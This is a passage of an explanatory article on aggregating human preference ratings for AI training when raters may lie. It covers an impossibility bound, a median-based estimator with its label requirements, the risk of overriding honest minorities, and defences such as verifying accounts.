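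With $k$ raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person, even if everyone else wants the opposite, or always choose between the same two options, even if nobody likes either.

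Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie. They estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. This requires an extra assumption, that the policy can adjust each feature independently. With $d$ features and $n$ labels from each rater, the incentive to lie shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average value is at most of the order of

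$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well each rater's labels cover the possible answers.

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second, because the method has to estimate each rater's weights separately. The second term is as small as the first only when $n$ reaches about $k^3$, which means 1,000 labels from each of 10 raters, or a million from each of 100. These figures come from an upper bound, so a real system might need fewer labels, but the method doesn't suit an assistant whose users each leave one or two ratings.

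### Honest minorities that look like outliers

The two raters in the last row of the table might not be exaggerating. Reply A might contain advice that is useless or dangerous for people with their medical condition, so they honestly give it a 0 and give B a 10. Their scores would be identical to those from the dishonest pair. Choosing by median score selects A, which is correct if the raters are lying. But if they are honest, B has the higher average value, and using the median disregards the people with the most at stake.

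No rule that uses only these scores can give the right answer in both cases. The guarantee for the median method doesn't avoid this problem, because the method's loss can approach zero only if the median and the average of the raters' weights agree about which features are good. They agree when opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but a small group with intense preferences can make them disagree.

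A developer might also defend against hostile raters by giving less weight to those who often disagree with the rest, or by removing labels far from the average. Like the earlier filtering of divided pairs, both steps can remove evidence of real differences along with the mistakes and attacks.

A developer can do better with information from outside the scores. Checking that each account belongs to a different person stops one attacker from voting fifty times and still lets fifty people with the same rare condition vote. Asking raters for a reason can also help, because a doctor can check a claim that the advice is dangerous. Neither step stops a real person from exaggerating their dislike of a blunt reply, because nobody else can check how strong that dislike is.
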